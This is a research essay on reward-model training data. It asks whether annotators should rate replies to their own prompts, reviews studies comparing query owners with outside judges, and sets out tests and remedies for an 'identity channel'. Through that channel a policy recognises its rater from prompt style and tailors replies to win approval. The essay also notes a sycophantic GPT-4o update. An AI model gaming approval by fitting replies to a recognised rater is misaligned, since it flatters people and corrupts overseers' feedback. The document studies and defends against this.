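An easier first test could use Community Alignment, a public dataset in which the same annotators responded to both prepared prompts and their own. Researchers could check whether each person favoured agreeable replies more often on the prompts they had written. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because everyone did the prepared prompts first and people's own prompts probably contain more opinions to agree with. But a clear difference would justify running the full experiment.

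## What is lost when the author does not rate

Reassignment removes the reward for recognising a prompt's author, but it also gives the choice to someone who may not know what the author wanted. Search engine developers have faced the same trade-off for decades. They pay people to judge search results, which can come from the judges' own queries or from other people's.

### People who judged results for their own searches

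The most direct comparison comes from Google's search engine. For *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) invited a large pool of paid judges in the United States to submit queries from their Google histories that they had entered for personal reasons, and collected 23,530 queries in 19 weeks.

They then ran six experiments, each on 4,420 to 5,000 of these queries. They assigned every query to its owner and five other judges picked at random. Each judge saw two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer if they had entered the query, or stated no preference. The screen did not show whose query it was, so owners could recognise their own only from memory.

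In five of the experiments, Chouldechova and Mease made one set worse on purpose. They assumed that Google's ranking is better, on average, than any rearrangement of it.

| Experiment | Better set | Worse set | Owners needed | Other judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | Google's 1st result, then its 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | Google's top ten | The top ten with two high results and two low ones swapped | 191 | 322 |
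| 3 | Google's top ten | The 11th and 12th results moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The same, with the 21st result in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| 5 | The top ten for a query of five or more words | The top ten for that query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

The last two columns show how many judges it would take to establish, at the usual 5% level, that the better set was better. A choice of the better set counted as +1, no preference as 0 and a choice of the worse set as −1. The number of judges must then exceed

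(1.96 × standard deviation / average score)²

so a slightly higher average can save many judges when the difference between the sets is subtle. If the standard deviation stays the same, raising the average from 0.03 to 0.04 cuts the number by 44%.

Owners had the higher average in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in experiments 1, 2 and 5. The largest difference was only 0.049, which is what would result if about 5 in 100 judges went from having no preference to choosing the better set. The comparison covers only 39% to 55% of the queries in each experiment, because many judges didn't complete their tasks.

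Both sets in Experiment 1 differed from Google's usual results in every place but the first, so owners are unlikely to have preferred Google's top ten just because they had seen it before. Personal taste doesn't easily explain the owners' advantage either. The standard was Google's ranking, and someone with unusual preferences should have matched it less often than other people did. The owners probably knew more about what their queries meant, and a developer who reassigns comparisons loses this knowledge along with the personal taste.

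Experiment 6 tested a real change that Google was considering. Paid judges had earlier rated the change fairly negatively, while measurements of live traffic were closer to neutral. In Experiment 6, the owners were roughly neutral and the other judges were again negative, and the difference was significant. This suggests that the owners represented real users better, but outsiders can't check this because Chouldechova and Mease could not reveal the change or publish the traffic data.

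In the first five experiments, strangers tended towards the right answer but less reliably than the owners, and the developer could make up for this with up to 79% more ratings. In experiment 6, if the owners were right, the strangers shared a mistake, and hiring more of them would only have made the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

Search companies rarely ask the person who wrote a query to judge its results, because they can't trace the queries in their logs back to individuals. Judges who submit their own queries eventually leave, and the queries they choose to submit aren't typical. The submitted queries contained about half as many spelling errors as a random sample. A developer who pays people to write prompts can already reach the authors, so it is tempting to let them rate.

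### Why rankings of whole systems barely change

Other search researchers found that it hardly matters who judges. Much of their evidence comes from TREC, a series of workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which research groups test search systems on the same topics and documents. The person who writes a topic normally judges the results. For each topic in one set, NIST collected independent judgements from the topic's writer and two other people, using 14 judges in all.

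Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, reported that the judgements differed substantially but ranked the competing systems in almost the same order. The usual measure of such similarity is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. NIST reports an average of 0.938, so on average the rankings from two sets of judgements put about 97% of pairs in the same order.

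This is compatible with the results from Google, where strangers also preferred the better set on average. A ranking of systems combines judgements on many topics, so individual errors largely cancel out. TREC's authors may also have had less private knowledge that another rater would lack, since they wrote topics for a test rather than because they needed the answer.

Strangers' errors don't cancel out if they all lean the same way. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared task experts who had written the topics, task experts who hadn't, and people who were neither authors nor experts. Agreement between the groups was low, and the systems' scores and rankings differed slightly but consistently. The paper's abstract exists in two versions, which both favour topic authors as judges but differ on whether others can replace them. One warns that people who are neither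 authors nor experts may not be able to replace those who are both. The other, which NIST lists under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), says that they may, with some caution.

These rankings are only partly reassuring for training on human ratings. A developer comparing two models can average over thousands of prompts, but a reward model has to learn which reply to a particular prompt is better, and authors and strangers disagree most about that.

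A stable ranking can also hide models that have adapted to particular judges. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), eight researchers rejudged the results for 43 queries from a popular 2019 TREC test, with two researchers per query. The queries came from Bing's search logs, so neither the old nor the new judges had written them. The new judgements often differed from the old, but tau between the rankings was still 0.897.

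The exceptions were mostly systems that used large language models to rank results or had learned from such models. Their positions varied most under the new judges, and some fell significantly. The best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80 against the original judgements. Parry and colleagues scored the new judges' own choices as if they came from a search system, and the highest score was 0.81. They suspect that anything higher would reflect the original judges' opinions instead of better search, because researchers have used this test for years to choose and improve their systems.

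The falls may have causes other than adaptation to the judges. Systems based on GPT-4o dropped when they started from a weak list of results but were steadier with a better one, and Parry and colleagues think the most likely cause is the systems' sensitivity to the order of the list. Still, if some models have adapted to one group of judges, a new group can reveal this even though most of the ranking stays the same.

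### Authors who changed their minds

Comparisons like these tend to treat the author's judgement as correct. Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) could check this in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, because the seven researchers wrote the 50 search topics themselves. The topics reflected their own interests, and they judged 10,333 web pages for them. Students at Waseda University in Japan and professional labellers from a Chinese company judged the same pages. Both groups could read a short description of what each topic's author wanted to find.

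The professionals spent about 41 seconds on each page, compared with 21 for the students and 26 for the authors. On one standard measure of search quality, the professionals' judgements ranked the systems much as the authors' did, with a tau of 0.74, compared with 0.49 for the students. Both estimates are rough because there were only 18 systems to rank, but they suggest that careful outside raters can replace authors much better than hurried ones can.

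The researchers then rechecked 218 pages that they had called irrelevant but both strangers had called relevant, at least one of them highly relevant. They accepted 102 of these, or 47%, as relevant after all. For many of the pages they now rated highly relevant, they noted that they didn't know how they had missed them. They had far fewer pages to check this time and knew that strangers had found them relevant, so they probably paid more attention. Even so, a comparison would normally have counted these 102 disagreements against the strangers, when the mistakes were the researchers' own.

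### Conversations rated by participants and by readers

Strangers may find chatbot conversations harder to judge than search results, because much depends on how a reply feels to the person who receives it. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) started from 1,920 conversations in which people had talked to one of four chatbots about an emotional situation and then answered rating questions. The researchers paid other people to read the conversations and answer the same questions.

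The readers' ratings of individual conversations correlated at only 0.32 with the participants' own, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Readers also agreed little with one another. Participants had rated the chatbots differently in happy and unhappy situations, but this difference disappeared in the readers' ratings. The average scores for each chatbot matched much better, with a correlation of 0.97, although the correlation between their ranks was 0.61 and not significant. As with search engines, strangers' ratings were more useful for comparing systems than for judging single cases.

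The readers' lack of private knowledge can't fully explain the poor match. Svikhnushina and Pu also gave the conversations to GPT-4, with detailed instructions, and its ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.58. GPT-4 had no more information about the participants than the readers did, so the text must have contained evidence that the readers didn't use. The researchers had already rejected a quarter of the readers' submissions for suspicious timing or contradictory answers. Better instructions and more careful raters might therefore recover part of the loss.

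However, the participants were acting out situations the researchers had assigned. Someone with a real problem knows much more about it than the conversation reveals, so strangers might do worse with real users.

Some qualities are harder for outsiders to judge than others. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They told the raters to take the perspective of the person looking for a film. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that came from the conversation rather than from the rater or chance.

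| Quality | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the recommendations | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Several raters together gave a fairly stable verdict on whether the recommendations were good, but not on whether the two people got on. The raters also struggled to tell qualities apart, and many of their ratings mainly reflected a general impression. Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the people in the conversations, so their figures measure how far strangers agree with each other, not whether those strangers are right about what the film seeker felt.

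### When fitting the person is the aim

A good reply often depends on who is asking. A beginner and a professional programmer may need different explanations of the same error, and only the person giving a speech knows whether a draft sounds like them. Chouldechova and Mease expected search companies to need owners' judgements more as they personalised their results, and thought that other people's might become "completely useless" for many experiments. Chat assistants that remember their users already personalise replies. If random strangers rate everything, a developer can reward a model for suiting a particular person only in ways that a stranger can see.

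This is a serious objection to reassignment, but the person who rates the training data usually isn't the person who uses the model. Replies fitted to Ana may not suit a user who writes like her.

A more general lesson might still carry over to users. Suppose that people who write long, careful prompts usually want long, careful answers. A model can learn this when authors rate, but with random raters it can learn it only if the raters guess that these authors want such answers. This link between writing and preferences probably holds for other people too if more than a thousand authors contribute a few conversations each, as in PRISM. But if 20 people produce most of the data, as in Anthropic's 2022 project, it may describe only those 20.

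Serving a person's purpose is also different from winning their approval. A tenant might ask for help writing a letter to get their deposit back from a landlord. They may give a higher rating to a furious letter that calls the landlord a thief, because it says what they feel, even if a polite one that cites the lease is more likely to work. The tenant chooses between the letters before seeing how the landlord responds to either.

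The tenant's approval is good evidence that the model understood the situation, mentioned the right flat and wrote a letter that sounds like something they would send. It is weaker evidence that the legal advice is correct, because a tenant who is wrong about their rights may prefer the letter that repeats the mistake. A stranger who knows some housing law can judge the advice better. OpenAI said of its flattering GPT-4o update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which reflects the same gap between what pleases people now and what helps them later.

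The gains from fitting a model to a person's taste also look modest so far, at least in experiments with little data on each person, such as those in *PRISM-X*. More data might increase the gains, but a personalised product doesn't have to learn about its users from annotators who rate their own prompts. Users can state their preferences, and a stranger can judge whether a reply follows them.

### Passing the author's intentions to the rater

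A developer can apply the same idea to training data by asking authors to write down what they want from a reply and showing this note to a random rater. Without this note, raters have to imagine the author. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one judge recruited by Parry and colleagues pictured someone worried about a sibling's future, and another pictured a medical reader who already knew the terms. The two judged the pages by very different standards.

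Raters may also stop trying. In *How Evaluator Domain Expertise Affects Search Result Relevance Judgments*, Kinney, Huffman and Zhai (2008) found that non-experts disagreed more about what specialised queries meant, and often seemed to give up and look for matching keywords. According to Sakai and colleagues, the same study found that statements of intent written by experts improved the non-experts' ratings.

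A detailed statement doesn't completely close the gap between the author's ratings and other people's. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, collected real searches from staff and students at the University of Sheffield. Each author described the search in a sentence, explained its background and said what would make a page relevant, in about 86 words altogether. For 16 of the searches, the author and five other people each judged the same 15 pages.

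| Type of search | Agreement between the author and another judge |
|---|---|
| Closed (one clear answer) | 84% |
| Open (no single answer) | 75% |
| All | 79% |

The other judges were less confident than the authors and went back to the description more often. One said it was sometimes "really hard to work out what they wanted". Every judge had the description, so the study can't show how much it helped. It does show a limit to what hiring more strangers can achieve, since a majority vote of all five agreed with the author on 79% of pages, no more often than a single judge did. In many of the remaining disagreements, most of the strangers must have shared a view that the author did not. Some of those may have been the author's mistakes, as in the study by Sakai and colleagues.

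Parry and colleagues tried fixed descriptions on three queries, with mixed results. Agreement still seemed to depend mainly on how ambiguous the query was, but three queries are too few to settle the question.

A statement can also reopen the identity channel, even if the developer draws raters at random. Suppose the rater sees the statement s but the model sees only the prompt x. The best reply y is then the one that maximises

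Σ_r p(r) × Σ_s p(s | x) × u_r(x, s, y)

Here p(r) is rater r's share of the ratings, p(s | x) is the probability that the author of prompt x wrote statement s, and u_r(x, s, y) is the probability that rater r approves of the reply after reading the statement. Clues to the author help the model predict the statement but no longer help it predict the rater.

Suppose Ana's statements always ask for a thorough answer and Ben's for a brief one, and random raters follow these wishes 80% of the time. As before, Ana and Ben write equal numbers of prompts, and Ana writes 90% of those that open with "Hi there". On these prompts, the long reply wins

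0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the time, and on the others it wins 26% of the time. When Ana and Ben rated the replies themselves, the figures were 76.5% and 32.5%. The model has almost the same reason to recognise Ana as before, because strangers are now applying her taste for her.

The developer can prevent this by also showing the statement to the policy and the reward model. The model then doesn't need to guess what Ana wants from how she writes. Her style could still help only if it carried information about the ratings beyond what is in the prompt and the statement, and random raters who have read the same text have no such information to act on. Most users won't write a statement, so the developer would also have to train on prompts without one and have strangers rate those replies without one.

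What authors put in their statements matters too. "My landlord has refused twice and I want the deposit back" gives the rater the author's purpose. An author who writes "I want a reply that agrees the landlord is a crook" is asking for approval, and a conscientious stranger who follows that statement will reward sycophancy as reliably as the author would have. A developer could therefore ask authors for facts and aims but not opinions or tastes, and collect the statement before the author sees any replies, so that the author can't write it to justify a favourite.

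Authors could also play a smaller part in the rating by marking only the replies based on a misunderstanding of the request, while strangers choose among the rest. This would use what only the author knows and reduce the influence of the author's taste, although some authors would probably also mark replies they merely disliked.

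## Other ways to measure and weaken the channel

Having strangers rate every reply costs money and loses some of what authors know, so a developer should first measure how strong the identity channel is in its own data. A team that has kept rater IDs can do this with four tests. If the channel matters, several remedies let authors keep rating replies to their own prompts.

### Predicting the rater from the prompt

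The team trains a classifier to predict who rated each comparison from the prompt alone, then compares it with always guessing the most active rater. If the busiest rater made 4% of the comparisons, this baseline is right 4% of the time. The team can also estimate how much information the prompt contains about the rater:

information ≥ H − average of −log₂(probability given to the true rater)

H is the uncertainty about the rater before anyone reads the prompt, which is 4.32 bits for 20 equally active raters. If the classifier always gives the true rater a probability of 25%, the second term is 2 bits, so the prompt contains at least 2.32 bits about the rater. A better classifier might extract more.

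Even simple classifiers can do well on short prompts. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, took 20 opening messages from each of 1,034 WildChat users, with a median length of 98 characters. One of their classifiers used only counts of words and word pairs:

| Users | Accuracy with 5 prompts per user | Accuracy with 20 prompts per user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.0% | 76.9% |
| 300 | 44.2% | 70.2% |
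| 1,034 | 38.7% | 62.3% |

Random guessing among 1,034 users would be right 0.1% of the time.

These figures may be too high. Pham and colleagues linked only about 10% of returning users in another version of WildChat. They tested on later conversations than those the attacker already had, removed duplicates, and kept at most two of a user's conversations with the same opening or ending. The filters that Patel and colleagues list don't remove near-copies, so their classifier may partly have recognised templates that a user pasted in repeatedly. A data team should remove such copies, avoid splitting a conversation between the training and test sets, and test on prompts from later weeks.

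High accuracy shows that the classifier can identify raters from prompts, but not that the raters differ in taste or that a trained model uses this information. The developer can also use the classifier to check whether reassignment has worked. Once the developer assigns raters at random, the classifier's accuracy should be no higher than the baseline. If it is higher, something such as routing by topic still links prompts to raters.

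### Reward models with and without rater IDs

Next, the team trains one reward model on the comparisons alone and another on the comparisons and rater IDs, as Geva and colleagues did with question-answering data. If the IDs improve predictions of held-out choices, the raters differ in ways that a model can learn.

A small improvement is harder to interpret, because the reward model may already have worked out the rater from the prompt. In the earlier example, Ana prefers long replies and Ben short ones, and Ana writes 90% of the prompts that open with "Hi there". The best possible predictions would then be right this often:

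| What the reward model can use | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither the greeting nor the ID | 54% |
| The greeting | 72% |
| The ID | 77% |

The ID adds only 5 points when the model's input includes the greeting, but 23 points when it doesn't. A team that ran the test only on ordinary prompts would seriously underestimate how much Ana and Ben differ. It could avoid this by running the test on comparisons with randomly drawn raters, so that the prompt doesn't indicate who the rater is.

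Plain-text IDs have sometimes lowered accuracy where learned vectors raised it, so the team should try both. A third reward model with shuffled IDs would show whether any gain comes just from the extra input.

### Annotator-disjoint splits

Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on new annotators during data collection and keeping test annotators out of the training set. For self-rated data, this means holding out all of a person's prompts and ratings together. If a reward model predicts the choices of people it trained on much better than those of new people, its score on a random split overstates how well it predicts new people's choices.

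Moving some of a new person's comparisons into the training set, as in the earlier experiments, shows whether the person is unfamiliar to the model or just hard to predict. It doesn't show whether the person's writing or their taste was unfamiliar, because when people rate their own writing, holding out a person always holds out both.

A randomly assigned batch separates the two. If the team reserves a fifth of the people for testing, about 16% of the batch's comparisons will have a familiar author and a new rater, and another 16% a new author and a familiar rater. Only 4% will have two new people, so the batch must be large.

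An annotator-disjoint split exposes a reward model's reliance on particular annotators but does not remove it. The reward model still learns the habits of the annotators in the training set, and the policy still trains against that reward model. After the test, the developer may even train the final version on data from all the annotators. The split can reduce the reliance only indirectly, for example if the developer uses it to choose the version that works best for new annotators, or sees the problem early enough to recruit more annotators.

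### Prompts rewritten in another annotator's style

The most direct test is to have a language model rewrite one of Ana's prompts in Ben's style, without changing the request, and compare the policy's replies to the two versions. If the replies to the rewritten prompt are shorter, as Ben prefers, the policy may be adapting to him. The team can run the same check on the reward model by scoring a long and a short reply under each version of the prompt and comparing the gaps between the scores.

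This test needs several controls. Rewriting can change a prompt in unintended ways, so the team should also have the model rewrite Ana's prompt in her own style. A model may also answer any casual message casually, so the team should include a rewrite in the style of someone who never rated anything. The team also needs to know Ben's taste from his ratings, so that it can predict the direction of the change before looking at the replies.

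The imitation also has to be good enough. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of 565 accounts, given only the username and the forum, then asked it who wrote them. It named the intended user for at least one of two imitations for 45% of the accounts that it called familiar and had recognised from real comments. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that it neither called familiar nor had recognised.

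Most annotators are probably as obscure as those 149 accounts, but a data team can show the rewriting model hundreds of one person's prompts, which the researchers did not do. The team can then check whether the classifier from the first test attributes the rewritten text to Ben.

If the replies don't change, the policy may still recognise Ben by his subjects, which this test holds fixed. A change in the predicted direction would be strong evidence of adaptation, especially if a policy trained on randomly assigned ratings didn't show it.

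### Caps and larger pools

The simplest remedy is to cap how many comparisons each person contributes and recruit more people to make up the difference, which makes individuals somewhat harder to recognise. In Patel and colleagues' results, a tenfold increase in users lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 15 points, and cutting the prompts per user from 20 to 5 lowered it by another 24. It was still right 39% of the time, about 400 times as often as random guessing.

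A cap does more to stop a model learning what each person likes. By the rough formula given earlier (2 / √n), these are the standard errors of a rater's weight on one feature under different caps, with the number of people needed to produce 118,000 comparisons, the size of Anthropic's helpfulness data:

| Comparisons per person | Standard error | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 0.025 | 18 |
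| 200 | 0.14 | 590 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 5,900 |

A model could still detect the earlier example's weight of 0.4 with 200 comparisons per person, but could hardly detect it with 20. A developer who capped comparisons at 20 per person would have to find, screen and train 5,900 people, whereas Anthropic's whole dataset came from 115.

A developer can also apply a cap after collection by discarding the excess, which may harm the model less than it seems. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on emails by employees of the energy company Enron. The median sender had written 2 emails and the busiest 5,049. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better, was 23.0 with at most 2 emails per sender, 19.9 with 5 and 19.5 with 10, so most of the benefit came from each sender's first few emails. Comparisons may behave differently, since each one contains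 much less information than an email.

Caps also don't stop a model from learning about a large group whose members write alike and want the same kind of reply.

### Paraphrasing prompts

A developer can have a language model reword every prompt before the policy and reward model see it. Desai and colleagues tested this defence by having Gemini 4 Argon make texts harder to attribute while preserving their meaning. They then had language models name the authors again:

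| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews | Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon | About 41% | About 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

The difference between reviews and papers is probably due to content, since a paraphrased paper still has the same research question and methods. Paraphrasing also did little to hide well-known writers. Opus 5.5 correctly named who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by people very familiar to it, and still did so for 27.5 on average after paraphrasing.

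People often choose the subject of their prompts, as they do with papers, and Pham and colleagues found that rewriting barely protected the chatbot users they studied. They also tried adding text that made an embedding model represent a conversation as being about something else. This made it harder to group a user's conversations together, but didn't meaningfully reduce the share of users whom the attack recognised. A developer could hardly use this method in training, since the false topic would become part of the request.

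Patel and colleagues found a larger effect on their classifiers. Replacing up to 30% of adjectives and adverbs with synonyms made no difference, but rewriting whole prompts lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 42.9%. That is still more than 400 times the rate for random guessing, so they are wrong to write that the fingerprint "vanishes entirely" under paraphrase.

Their test is also biased towards the defence, because the classifier was trained on original prompts and tested on paraphrased ones. If a developer paraphrases the training data, a model can learn whichever clues survive, such as a person's favourite subjects or the order in which they make their points. A fair test would train the classifier on paraphrased prompts too.

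Rewording can also remove something the model needs. An angry message may call for a different answer from a calm one, and a model trained only on tidy prompts may handle users' typing errors less well. The developer should reword the prompt before generating the replies, so that the author rates replies to the reworded version.

### Machine-written prompts

If a language model writes the prompts and the developer assigns them to raters at random, an opening prompt contains no information about its rater. This blocks the identity channel as completely as reassignment does, until the rater writes a follow-up message. However, the prompts may not resemble what people really ask, and they don't draw on the rater's knowledge of a real need.

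Annotators may also use a language model to write prompts they are supposed to write themselves, which can make them hard to identify. In the study by Desai and colleagues, a detector classified 770 of the 1,559 published reviews as machine-written, and the models named the writer of only 1% to 4% of those. But the people who had used AI may also have been less well known, and the models had only one text by each person.

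A model that trains on hundreds of prompts by the same annotator can use other clues to recognise them. The annotator may still choose the subjects, and their choice of assistant can also be a clue. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could correctly name the developer for about 98% or more of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If only one person in a small team writes prompts with Gemini, its style identifies that person. Having everyone use the same assistant makes them harder to tell apart, but the developer is then paying people for prompts it could have generated itself.

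### Removing identity inside the reward model

Instead of changing the prompt, a developer can try to make the reward model ignore who wrote it. A reward model first converts its input into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which it calculates the score. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the annotator from this representation. The reward model learns to predict the ratings while making the adversary fail, by minimising

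rating loss − λ × adversary's loss

where a loss measures how wrong a network's predictions are, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives to hiding the annotator.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this method on traits of Twitter users. A small network learned either to judge the sentiment of a tweet or to predict whether it mentioned another user. Meanwhile, an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age group. Each trait had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the end of training, the adversary was right only about that often. The researchers then trained a new classifier on the finished representations:

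| Trait | Task | New classifier, no removal | New classifier, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race | Mentions | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender | Mentions | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age group | Mentions | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The new classifier had the same design as the adversary, so the adversary's failure had been misleading. Using five adversaries at once lowered the figure from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its task. A developer who tries this method, or a newer one, should therefore check it with a freshly trained classifier.

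Removing the annotator's identity would probably be even harder with self-rated data. When Elazar and Goldberg made race predictive of sentiment, the new classifier identified race correctly 60.6% of the time after removal, compared with 56.0% when the two were unrelated. In self-rated data, the annotator's identity does help to predict the rating, so the reward model predicts ratings better if it keeps that information. There are also far more than two annotators to hide, and the subjects they write about reveal who they are. Removing all information about a person who writes mainly about tax law could remove much of what the reward model needs to judge answers about tax.

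Small remnants matter because reinforcement learning can amplify them. Suppose the reward model still scores long replies 0.2 points higher on prompts in Ana's style. With the strong optimisation from the earlier example (k = 3), a policy that initially gave long replies to half of those prompts would end up giving them to 65%.

### A formal limit on one person's influence

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model would have been almost the same without a certain part of its data. In the user-level version, that part is everything one person contributed. For any set S of possible trained models, the guarantee is

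P(result in S, with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without it) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means a stricter limit, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including the person can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the formal limit is very loose, although the actual influence may be much smaller.

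Chua and colleagues describe one way to train a model under such a guarantee:

1. Draw a random batch of people and some of each person's records.
2. Average the changes to the model that each person's records call for.
3. Shrink any person's average change that exceeds a fixed size.
4. Combine the changes, add random noise and update the model.

The third step limits each person's influence on each update, however much they wrote, and the noise hides the influence that remains. This can make the model much worse at predicting text. On the Enron emails, the method's best perplexity was 29.9 with ε = 8 and 34.0 with ε = 1, compared with 19.5 for ordinary training on up to ten emails per person.

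The guarantee has to cover all of a person's comparisons together. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies differential privacy to Anthropic's 2022 data, but it only limits the influence of a single comparison. By the simplest calculation, the ε for a person is the ε for one comparison times the number they made. Even a very strict ε of 0.01 per comparison becomes 65 for someone who made 6,500, which is no meaningful limit. Outsiders can't set the limit per person with this dataset because it doesn't include worker IDs.

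Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protect all of a person's choices together but treat the prompts and replies as public, so their method doesn't hide who wrote a prompt. It could still weaken the identity channel, because recognising Ana is of little use to a reward model if her choices have hardly influenced it.

The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 people contributing 50 choices each. With ε = 8, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 63% of the time. With ε = 3, that fell to 39%, so training had made the model worse.

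Concentrated data makes this trade-off harsher. For the same total number of choices and ε = 3, the noise more than tripled when each person contributed 50 choices instead of 5. An older technique, randomised response, shows why. It flips some choices at random, and keeps each one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−ε/m))

where m is the number of choices per person. With ε = 8 and 50 choices, it keeps 54% of them. With 6,500 choices, it keeps 50.03%, which makes the data almost indistinguishable from coin tosses. User-level privacy is therefore least practical where a few annotators do most of the work, which is also where the identity channel is likely to be strongest.

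### How these remedies compare with reassignment

Paraphrasing and adversarial removal make the author harder to recognise, while caps and differential privacy limit what a model can learn about each person. All of these methods still let a policy gain approval by recognising the author and fitting its reply to them. In the earlier example with four raters, if paraphrasing lowered the policy's chance of guessing the author from 80% to 60%, the approval advantage of fitted replies over plain ones would fall from 12 percentage points to 4. If raters were assigned at random, recognising the author would not help the policy gain approval.

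Defences that hide the author may also weaken as models improve. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of Reddit comments nearly twice as often as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Reassignment shouldn't weaken in the same way, because it doesn't depend on the model failing to recognise anyone.

The other remedies are still useful where reassignment falls short. For example, a cap can stop one person from dominating a small group that handles all the prompts in one language. Companies that train on feedback from their own users may not be able to show private conversations to strangers. These companies often have many users who each give little feedback, which is when caps and user-level privacy have the smallest drawbacks.
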